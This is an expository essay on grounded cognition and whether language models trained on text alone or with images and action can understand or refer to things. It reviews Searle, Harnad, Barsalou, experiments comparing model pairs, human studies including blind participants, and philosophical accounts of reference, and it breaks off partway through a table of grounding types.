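# Grounded cognition and what visual and embodied training adds to language models

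## The grounding problem and how models can test it

Grounded cognition is a theory in cognitive science that people remember, reason and understand words with the help of the systems they use to see, hear, feel and move. It holds that this is as true of abstract thoughts as of thoughts about concrete things like dogs and hammers. The opposing view treats thinking as a separate module that receives input from perception, works on its own symbols, and passes the result to action to be carried out. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, Lawrence Barsalou (2020) describes the most basic difficulty for that view as the grounding problem, the question of how such symbols connect to perception and the world.

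Until recently, nobody could study a learner that had only language, because everyone who reads also has a body, and even people born blind touch and hear. A language model trained only on text comes close. Laboratories now also train models on images and on the actions of agents in real or simulated worlds. Researchers can compare these with text-only models to test some, but not all, of an old philosophical dispute by experiment.

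### The room and the dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against the idea that a computer with the right program literally understands. He imagined that he was locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers, without knowing that the symbols are questions and answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand either.

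One reply was to put the computer in a robot, with a television camera to see and limbs to act. Searle thought this changed nothing, because the man inside the room would still be matching shapes. He would not know that some of the symbols coming in were from the camera, or that some of those going out moved the robot's legs.

Ten years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the puzzle in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) and gave a second example. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find each unknown word defined by more unknown words. This would be hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, helped by a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that any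 purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

His solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A learner forms detectors that pick out horses and stripes in visual input, and attaches names to them. "Zebra" can then be defined as a horse with stripes, so its grounding comes from the words "horse" and "stripes". Someone who has never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one.

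*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) estimated how many words need this direct contact. It treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Definitions run in circles, so a reader can understand the words in a circle only by already knowing at least one of them. The smallest set of words that breaks every circle came to about 1% of a dictionary. The calculation ignores grammar and gives each word a single meaning, so it shows what could suffice in principle. Still, it suggests that even if perception is indispensable, a learner may need rather little of it.

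Searle and Harnad disagree about whether a camera gives a system anything more than additional symbols, which matters for models that take images. In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with the chatbot GPT-4, Harnad (2024) admits surprise at how well such systems perform but still denies that they understand. He argues that Searle's argument works only against programs, because a man can carry out any program by hand but cannot become a robot's sensors and motors by following rules. Harnad's standard is a robot that matches a person's abilities in the world as well as in conversation. A model that receives photographs as files of numbers falls far short of that standard, and Searle would call the numbers more symbols.

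### Three claims

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics of language models tend to merge several charges into one. Criticisms about grounding likewise merge at least three claims.

Harnad holds the *meaning claim*, that words mean nothing to a system unless some of them connect to the world through perception or action. Searle goes further and denies that adding perception to a program would help. Test scores can't settle the matter, because Searle's story assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers without understanding them. The replies are also philosophical. For instance, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by working on text to which people have already given meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply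 divided" on whether such models understand what they read and write.

The *format claim* is that concepts are stored in perceptual form, so that thinking of a dog partly re-creates the experience of perceiving one. Psychologists call such representations modal, and those not tied to any sense amodal. Someone can accept the meaning claim but reject the format claim, because a concept can be grounded and still be a string of symbols, as in Harnad's zebra example. The format claim is about human brains, so experiments on models provide only indirect evidence about it. If a text-only model does a task well, the task does not require perceptual input. This counts against any theory that says it does, but does not show how people do the task.

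The *training claim* is that learning from images or action makes a learner better, or at least different. This is the claim that researchers can test directly with models, by training two, giving images to only one, and comparing them. The claim includes "different" because a model could come to organise its concepts in another way without answering any more questions correctly.

### How a model learns from text

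A language model is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, write it in the standard form:

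L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Researchers usually report the average per token or the perplexity, which is e raised to that average, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

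The model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A token's starting vector, called its embedding, is the same wherever the token appears. A stack of layers then revises this vector based on the tokens before it, producing hidden states, or activations. "Bank" has one embedding, but its hidden states after "river" and after "savings" differ. Researchers often measure how similarly the model treats two words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions.

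### How an image gets in

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. To feed an image to a language model, software cuts it into square patches and turns each patch into a vector of the same length as a token's embedding. The model's later layers then process these vectors and the word embeddings as one sequence.

A vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images, often turns the patches into vectors. Tong and colleagues use one called SigLIP 2 and keep it frozen, so its parameters do not change while the rest of the model learns. SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, so language has already influenced the vectors it produces. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, use a simpler design without a trained encoder. They cut images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and use a single layer to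 map each patch directly to a vector.

The same paper distinguishes two ways of training models on images and text. In late fusion, which it calls the dominant approach, engineers connect a finished language model to a finished vision encoder with a small projection layer that translates between their vectors, then continue training on images with text. In native multimodal training, a single model learns from text and images together from the start. Late fusion takes less compute because it reuses existing models. But the language model's concepts have formed before training on images begins, so a late-fusion experiment tests whether vision can revise them. An experiment with native training tests whether vision changes how concepts form.

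### What would count as evidence

When we compare a vision-trained model with a text-only model, evidence that the vision-trained one has gained something can come at three levels.

The two models answer differently when the input contains only text. Images are left out because a model that can see a picture has an obvious advantage on questions about it. Without them, any difference between the models has to come from their training. For example, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, ask whether a person standing with hands behind the back has elbows higher or lower than the hips, which most people can answer by picturing the pose.

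At the level of information, the hidden states differ. One method is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as an object's colour, from the activations. Yang and colleagues instead compare the vectors directly. For 349 triples such as *small*, *little* and *big*, they check whether a word's vector is closer to that of its synonym than to that of its opposite. Text makes this difficult because opposites appear in much the same sentences.

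A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Tests at the level of use therefore check whether the answers depend on it, most directly by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the answers change. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares a model's text-processing part before and after visual training, on tasks that exist both as pictures and as written descriptions. Its main analysis includes only models that do better on the pictures, which confirms that the useful visual features are there. It concludes that the models fail to use their visual representations when the task is given as text.

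Evidence at one level does not guarantee evidence at the others. Behaviour can improve while the mechanism remains unknown, and the vectors can differ clearly without changing any answer.

### Matched pairs and what spoils them

A fair comparison requires a matched pair, meaning two models that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they trained on visual or embodied input. Late fusion provides rough pairs because the original language model usually remains available. Yang and colleagues used six such pairs. The models in these pairs differ in more than vision, and four confounds recur.

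The most obvious confound is extra data. In their scaling study, Wu and colleagues held text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of image-text material. The models with images did better on text-only spatial puzzles, but they had also had up to 30% more training, and the added material included text that the baseline never received. In late fusion, the extra training may have little to do with images. On Yang and colleagues' synonym test, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored 63.04%, almost the same as the plain text model Qwen2-7B at 63.32%. The version of that text model with added training in following instructions scored 66.19%. Vision therefore appears to make almost no difference when compared with the plain text model, but to lower the score by about three points when compared with the instruction-trained one.

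In *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up by the same group, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for extra data. They gave both models the same text, captions included, in the same order, but replaced every image vector in one model's training with a blank filler of the same length. Across the sizes and budgets they compared, the two versions' losses on plain text differed by at most about 0.13%. At the largest size, however, the model trained on real images scored 44.25% on spatial problems posed in words, compared with 39.87% for the other model. This is the cleanest design of those described here, and it shows that near-identical loss cannot rule out a difference in a particular skill.

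The wording of captions is a less obvious problem. Captions are short and do not read like books or web pages, so adding them changes the language a model learns from. Tong and colleagues trained models on text plus raw video with no captions, and on text plus captioned images. The video model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a text-only baseline, while the caption model had the worst perplexity of all the mixtures. Tong and colleagues suspect the captions, and the video result suggests that the images themselves were not the cause. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of models trained on limited data, trained two kinds of model on the text and captions from its multimodal runs, without the images. Both scored lower on a grammar test than the same kinds of model trained on the original text. For at least one of the two, the caption version also had fewer training updates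 (6,221 against 6,827), so the wording may not be the whole cause. Without these image-free runs, a comparison between the multimodal and text-only models could have led researchers to blame vision for the entire drop.

Forgetting is a particular problem for late-fusion models, since further training on images can overwrite what a model had already learned. *LinguDistill* (2026) reports that this often erodes language ability even on tasks with no images. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) tested the text models Llama 3 and Mistral before and after training on visual instructions. Accuracy fell on most language datasets, with especially large drops on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). If a late-fusion model ties with its text-only parent, then, vision may have added nothing, or forgetting may have cancelled out what it added. When a late-fusion model does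 well, Tong and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell what came from the images and what the language model already had.

Another factor is model size, which can outweigh all the others. In the blank-filler experiment, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the spatial score from 15.10% to 39.87% without any visual content. Real images added 4.38 points at the largest size, so a modest mismatch in size could produce or hide an effect that large. The benefit of images did not grow steadily with size. It was 3.62 points in a model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points at both 590 million and 874 million, and absent at one of the six sizes. Wu and colleagues trained only one pair of models at each size, so some of that unevenness may be chance. Parameters also need to be counted carefully. The default model of Tong and colleagues has 2.3 billion, but only 1.5 billion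 of them process any one token, because some are separate for words and images.

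## How perception and action might support abstract thought

Comparing models can test grounded cognition only if the theory specifies what perception contributes. *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) presents one of the most detailed versions of the theory, and tries to answer the common complaint that a mind built from perception could do no more than a camera. A photograph of a picnic records the light at each point, but it does not classify anything as a table or a watermelon, or infer anything that is out of view. Putting a photograph of snow next to one of a ball does not produce the idea of a snowball. A mind has to classify, infer and combine ideas, and it also has to think about things like truth, which have no appearance.

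### From perceiving to thinking

Barsalou's theory starts with attention. When someone looks at a ball, different neurons respond to its shape, colour, texture and position. If the person attends to the shape, memory stores a record of the neurons that represent shape and leaves out most of the rest. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. It is not a mental picture, and it need not be conscious. This lets him answer the old objection that people can picture only a triangle with particular angles, not a triangle in general. In his account, neurons that respond to lines of any length and corners of any angle can together represent every triangle. The same process applies to sound, touch and movement, and to what he calls introspection, which includes emotions and mental operations such as comparing two things.

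Related symbols then become linked in memory. Someone who walks around a car, looks under the hood and presses the pedal stores views, sounds and bodily sensations, organised by where and when they occurred. After experience with many cars, the person has a simulator, a body of knowledge that can produce any number of simulations of cars. In this theory, the simulator is the person's concept of a car. Each simulation partly re-creates the brain activity of perceiving a car or acting on one. Words also have simulators, built from memories of hearing and reading them, which become linked to the simulators for things. The word "car" then sets off a simulation of a car, and the grammar of a sentence guides how simulations combine.

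The relation "above" shows how simulations combine. By attending to many scenes, a person extracts two regions of space, with the focus on the upper one. "Below" uses the same two regions with the focus on the lower one. Simulating a balloon in the upper region and a cloud in the lower one represents a balloon above a cloud. The lower region could instead hold another relation, such as a jet to the left of a cloud, and this nesting can continue without limit. Logicians get the same flexibility from expressions such as ABOVE(balloon, cloud), and Barsalou accepts that any serious theory of concepts must provide it.

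A simulation becomes a proposition, which can be true or false, when a person applies it to the world. Suppose someone sees a shape in the sky, and their simulator for jets produces a simulation that fits it. Fusing the simulation with the perceived shape amounts to judging that the thing is a jet. It also leads the person to expect, for instance, that the jet has passengers inside and will eventually land at an airport.

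### Truth, negation and "or"

Barsalou uses the concept of truth to show that the theory extends to abstract concepts. If someone says there is a balloon above a cloud outside, the listener simulates the scene, looks at the sky, compares the two and finds that they fit. After many such episodes, the listener can simulate the experience of a thought fitting the world, and Barsalou proposes that this is the core of the everyday concept of truth. His account combines three things: a sequence of events, attention to one part of it (the successful fit), and memories of the mental act of comparing.

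Falsity involves the same sequence, except that the simulation doesn't fit the scene. In negation, the simulation itself marks the region above the cloud as having no balloon. If the actual sky has no balloon there, the simulation fits, and it is true that there is no balloon above the cloud. Anger is related to falsity because it involves a goal, or simulated state of the world, that doesn't match what happens. Barsalou thinks babies have the raw material for all of these concepts before they can talk, since they constantly expect food or comfort and either get it or don't.

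To explain "or", he imagines someone who remembers a tree on the left and a barn on the right but has forgotten what stood between them. The person alternates between simulating a horse and a cow in the gap.

Barsalou's theory explains reasoning in two ways. If every Macintosh a person has met came with a mouse, their simulation of a new Macintosh will include one, so they conclude that it has a mouse without using a rule of logic. For formal logic, Barsalou suggests that students watch a teacher write out the steps and learn to simulate the written marks themselves: "if X then Y", then "X", then "Y". On this account, formal reasoning still involves perception, in this case of written notation.

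As Barsalou himself says, this shows at most that a perceptual system *could* represent such concepts. He sets aside the formal senses of truth and leaves open how the mind decides that a simulation fits well enough. That is a large gap, because the truth example depends heavily on this comparison. A critic could agree that both things being compared are perceptual and still hold that comparing is a general operation, not part of any perceptual system such as vision or hearing.

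The commentary *Perceiving abstract concepts* (1999) objected that Barsalou's theory makes no clear, testable prediction about which simulation should accompany a particular abstract concept. His evidence on this point was a pilot study in which people listing the features of concepts mentioned events and inner states more often for truth and magic than for cars and watermelons. In 2020, Barsalou still listed symbolic processing and abstract concepts among the field's challenges.

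### Metaphor, feeling and conversation

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had already proposed another route to abstract thought, in which people understand abstract things through concrete ones. In their example, people model anger on hot liquid bursting out of a container. Barsalou replies that someone who knew only this metaphor would not know what anger is, and would need some direct knowledge of anger to tell which features of the liquid apply to it. The phrase "exploded in anger" may not involve liquid at all, because "explode" could have gained a second meaning. Metaphor therefore seems better suited to extending an abstract concept than to creating one.

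Other accounts ground abstract concepts in feelings and in what people learn from others. *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) reviews evidence for both. Interoception, the sensing of the inside of one's own body, dominates people's ratings of emotion concepts, and facial muscles become active when people judge the meaning of emotion words. Mouth movements matter more for abstract concepts than for concrete ones, especially for social concepts and internal states. Anna Borghi and Ferdinand Binkofski develop the social idea in *Words as Social Tools* (2014). Cases of justice, for example, do not look alike, so a learner depends more on other people to explain what the word covers.

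These accounts may be compatible, because "abstract" may cover several kinds of concept. The concept of grief could depend on bodily feeling, and that of religion on conversation. Number concepts have a particular link to the hands, perhaps because children count on their fingers.

### Symbols, hubs and words

The main rival to Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols holds that the brain translates perception into an amodal code, whose symbols are as arbitrarily related to what they stand for as words are. Turning a perceptual symbol for a cup on its side represents a tipped cup, while turning the printed word "cup" does not. Besides the problem of connecting amodal symbols to the world, Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how the brain translates perception into this code, that there is little direct evidence the code exists, and that amodal theories can accommodate almost any result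 after the fact. He also argues that if each amodal symbol needs stored perceptions to connect it to the world, those perceptions could do everything the symbol does, making it redundant. This last argument is not conclusive, since a single code shared by all the senses might still be a more efficient way to combine the information they supply.

Hub-and-spoke models are a middle position in which brain areas for particular senses and for movement, the spokes, connect to a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, towards the front of the brain on each side. The hub learns which properties go together, such as the colour, taste and name of a banana. The best-known evidence for the hub comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages this region. Patients lose knowledge of what things are, whether they are tested with words, pictures or sounds. Barsalou's theory also includes brain areas that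 integrate the senses, but he follows the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio in holding that these areas store only instructions for reactivating sensory and motor areas. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the hub has content of its own and can support thought without the spokes.

Language might also supply much of a concept. In the 1990s, researchers derived a vector for each word from the contexts in which it appeared in text, much as language models now learn embeddings, and proposed that such vectors underlie human understanding. Few theorists now argue that concepts are purely sensorimotor or purely linguistic. Banks and Connell note that many recent theories give concepts both a sensorimotor part and a linguistic part, and that many also assume abstract concepts rely less on the sensorimotor part. The question for these theories is how much each part contributes.

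### Action words and the motor system

In a famous brain-scan result in favour of grounding, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller reported in 2004 that action words activate the motor and premotor cortex somatotopically, meaning according to the brain's map of the body. For example, "kick" activates roughly the region that controls the leg.

In 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected that such activity might follow understanding without being part of it. A description of a lemon can make a reader's mouth water, but nobody thinks saliva is part of the concept. Likewise, activity could spread from an amodal concept of kicking to the motor system after the reader has understood the word. A scan showing that both are active cannot settle whether understanding depends on the motor activity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common compromise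 along these lines, in which amodal symbols are central to understanding and simulations are peripheral.

Evidence that understanding a sentence changes how people move would strengthen the case, though it would not fully meet the objection. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported such evidence in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving towards the body after reading "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, and responses averaged 1,766 milliseconds. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* notes that the original study also found the effect for abstract sentences, which made it especially attractive as evidence about abstract thought.

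It has not held up well. For Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, 18 laboratories ran one version of the experiment and analysed data from 1,278 people. Both of the original researchers took part. The team decided in advance that it would count an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the average was close to zero. These are the mean times that native English speakers took to begin moving:

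| | Hand moves towards body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes action towards body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes action away from body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

Matching saved one millisecond in the first row and cost one in the second.

Defenders have replied that the procedure was complicated. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, points out that participants heard the sentences, had to decide on each trial whether to respond, and followed a direction cue that could change every time. It also notes that individual results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and one the reverse, so the average may hide a real effect. Even if it does, an effect that reverses in many people supports the theory much less than the original report did, since that report predicted the effect's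 direction.

The effect would have been ambiguous even if it had replicated. *Sentence-based mental simulations* observes that many of the sentences end in phrases such as "to you", so participants might be reacting to the last few words without simulating the whole event. Morey and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of experiment, since the failed replication has little bearing on brain scans or quite different behavioural tasks.

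The better reply to Mahon and Caramazza comes from brain damage, which can show whether understanding depends on a region. In 1999 Barsalou cited patients whose knowledge of categories such as birds was impaired by damage to visual areas, and others whose knowledge of tools was impaired by damage to areas for movement and touch. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan because it shows that knowledge suffers when the region is damaged. It still does not prove that the knowledge has a visual format, since a region that handles vision might also hold other kinds of information. Studying people who have never seen is one way to check.

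### What people know about things they have never seen

People blind from birth share much of sighted people's knowledge of how animals look, which suggests that thinking about appearance does not require visual memories. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 on tasks that included ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

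Colour was also the easiest property for sighted people to describe. If blind people had only memorised descriptions, colour should have produced the *most* agreement. Kim and colleagues concluded that their blind participants inferred much of an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. A person who knows that something is a bird can infer that it has feathers without being told. In Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019), a Johns Hopkins University press release, the researchers trace this knowledge to communication with other members of the same culture. Language can therefore teach much about appearance indirectly, by giving listeners facts to reason from.

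People can know a fact without using it to organise their thinking. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. More recently, in the preregistered study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people conveyed concepts in silent gestures and listed the concepts' features. Blind people gestured relatively less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people can pick up. Blind participants also listed fewer perceptual features for animals. These differences appear where touch cannot replace sight, as a grounded theory would predict.

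The brain data are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged the similarity of pairs of birds, such as crow and dove, differently, yet the blind participants' brains still showed robust specialisation for living things. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes related evidence that an area of supposedly visual cortex represents the shapes of objects in both blind and sighted people. Activity in a "visual" area, or damage to one, is therefore poor evidence that a concept consists of visual memories. These findings do not show that the area's code is amodal, however, because blind people can learn shape by touch.

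*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses the finding that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which normally handles vision, responds to language. Their brains therefore differ from sighted brains in more than the missing visual input. Blind people also touch and hear, so they do not learn from language alone. Their knowledge is strong evidence that vision is not necessary for most concepts, including many visual ones, but it does not show that a learner could manage without any senses.

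### Rating words by experience

Most of this evidence concerns a few senses and a few kinds of word. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which Dermot Lynott and colleagues compiled for about 40,000 English words, allow much broader comparisons. Raters scored from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of eleven dimensions. Six are perceptual: vision, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception. The other five are actions with the hand and arm, foot and leg, head, mouth and torso. To summarise a word in one number, researchers can use

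S = (x₁³ + x₂³ + … + x₁₁³)^(1/3)

where each x is one of the eleven ratings. Cubing makes the strongest dimensions count most. A word with a 5 for vision and zeros elsewhere scores 5, and adding a 2 for touch raises this only to about 5.1. The maximum is 11.12.

Banks and Connell used these ratings to test whether abstract categories have weaker links to experience than concrete ones. They started from 67 concrete and 50 abstract categories. For each category, 60 British English speakers had named as many members as they could in a minute. Ratings were available for 2,082 of the answers, such as "chair" for furniture and "seconds" for units of time. The concrete answers averaged 5.23 on the combined score and the abstract ones 4.79. Banks and Connell describe this as a difference of about 4% of the scale, but most answers fall in the middle of the scale, and by the standard deviations they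 report the gap is a moderate one of about half a standard deviation. The two kinds of category still overlap considerably. Chemical elements and metals scored low for concrete categories, while the abstract categories "symptoms of illness" and "social gatherings" scored as high as tools or vegetables.

Concrete and abstract categories differed more clearly in the kind of experience involved than in the amount. Vision was strong for both. Concrete categories had higher ratings for touch and hand movements, and abstract ones for hearing, interoception and movements of the mouth and head. Vision dominated every group of categories except those concerned with inner life, such as emotions and personal qualities. Members of abstract categories also had ratings about as similar to one another as members of concrete categories, with average distances of 2.23 and 2.25. This counts against the idea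 that shared experience unites only the members of concrete categories.

The result depends partly on what counts as abstract. The abstract group includes racket sports and art forms, and sport accounts for most of the group's leg and torso movement. Some readers might not consider tennis abstract in the way that truth or disjunction is. The analysis was also exploratory, and the ratings record what people believe about their experience. A person can report that pain is felt inside the body without re-creating any pain to understand the word. The ratings therefore show that many abstract words have rich links to experience, but not whether understanding depends on those links.

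### What a learner with only text should lack

None of these theories was about language models, but each has consequences for a learner that has only text. Barsalou's theory leads to the boldest prediction, that such a learner should do badly on physical arrangements unless somebody has described them. In his example, a text says that a cup on Anna's desk contains pens and pencils. A reader who simulates the scene sees that the pens and pencils stand upright and lean against the rim, and that they would lie flat in a drawer. He argues that an amodal system would either miss such inferences or need cumbersome logical formulas to make them.

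The theory also implies that a text-only learner will have trouble with the everyday concept of truth, because it can check a sentence only against other sentences, not against a scene. It should have less trouble with formal logic. If students learn logic by simulating written symbols, text contains almost everything needed to learn it.

Theories that divide concepts between language and experience predict that text-only learners will do worst on properties that people perceive but seldom put into words, and that adding images will improve only their knowledge of visual properties. Judging by the Lancaster ratings, images should help more with the shapes of tools than with emotions, for which people report relying mainly on sensations inside the body. A hub-and-spoke theorist might also expect images to change which concepts a learner treats as similar, even where its answers stay the same.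 If language carries most of a concept, adding images should have little effect on either the learner's knowledge or the concepts it treats as similar.

Even if a text-only model reliably made Barsalou's inferences, a grounded theorist could reply that people with bodies wrote its training text, and that the model had learned from the results of their mental simulations. The most informative tests therefore use arrangements of objects that nobody is likely to have written about.

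## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to things

Defenders of text-only models can best answer the claim that these models cannot learn meaning by pointing out that people with bodies wrote the training text. When people who have seen coconuts write "coconut", the word already refers to coconuts. The dispute is whether the word still refers to them when a model trained on that writing uses it.

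### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that words learned from text alone cannot refer to things. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict one castaway's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and begins to answer in that castaway's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can only give a stock reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" When she asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it cannot give useful advice.

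The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses it to get across. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke.
2. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
3. A language model's training data contain only form, meaning marks, bytes or sounds.
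4. Form alone carries too little information to recover the intents or what they concern.
5. A model trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller's argument depends mainly on the claim that form carries too little information. They support it with a second example, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing a program run. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program, because its training data don't show what programs do when they run. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer equipped it to recognise them, but they count this as partial grounding.

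That concession weakens the argument, because ordinary writing is full of similar material, such as questions followed by answers and instructions followed by reports of what happened. Calling text "only form" describes its format but doesn't establish how much can be learned about the world from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a mathematical result that a one-dimensional record of a system's behaviour is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of the many-dimensional system behind it. This result doesn't prove that text is such a record, but the fact that text is only form doesn't rule it out.

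The argument also implied that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a language model of the time, with the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that newer models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller had already allowed for such successes. They wrote that very accurate translation by models trained without paired sentences would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that translation does not require understanding. If every success can be redescribed in this way, the argument no longer yields any predictions about performance.

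The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish learning what a word refers to from using a word that does refer. A speaker might use a word that refers to something without having learned what it refers to.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. People can think about things that don't exist, such as an "aphid-sized accordion", and things that couldn't, such as a perpetual motion machine. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" is not tied to any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or be an electronic tag inside the envelope. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.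 According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies in these links to paying, letters and delivery, and reference is an optional part of a concept, as colour is. A model whose internal states have the right links would then have much of the meaning, and researchers could find out whether it does only by examining those states.

In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, everything looks and behaves as it does on Earth, but the liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have linked "water" to rain, rivers and thirst in the same way, yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Such links alone therefore cannot determine what a word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think conceptual role might be enough for logical words such as "and", whose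 meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Conceptual role also seems a good account of much of the meaning of "justice", but a poor account of "coconut", because knowing which things are coconuts is a large part of knowing the word.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics, though with significant limits on what it could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they can't think, but he does not conclude that they do. His argument does little to show that text-only models can refer to physical objects such as coconuts.

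### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen give a more direct account of how a word learned from text alone could refer to coconuts. In their example, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has never met Peano, and all he knows about him comes from one mistaken sentence. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts.

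A language model learns from words with these same histories, so its words may refer to things as Luke's do, even though it cannot trace those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen claim this only for the words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. They also do not conclusively prove that a model belongs to the community whose words it uses.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as to refer to the same kind of stuff as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that speakers need not intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. But Putnam's requirement is weaker than that, and whether a model could meet it remains controversial.

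Luke already knows what people and proofs are, and the person who confuses elms with beeches has seen trees. These examples show that a speaker can borrow any one word, but not that a learner could borrow every word at once, as someone with only Harnad's dictionary would have to.

### What reference requires

Coelho Mollo and Millière approach the problem by asking what makes any internal state, in a brain or a machine, be about something. They call the version that arises for language models the vector grounding problem, because these models work on vectors where older programs worked on symbols. Much of the confusion, they argue, comes from using "grounding" for five different connections:

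| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with the thing it stands for |
| Sensorimotor | A word with representations of perception and movement |
| Relational | A word with other words |
| Communicative | Speakers' understandings of a word in conversation |
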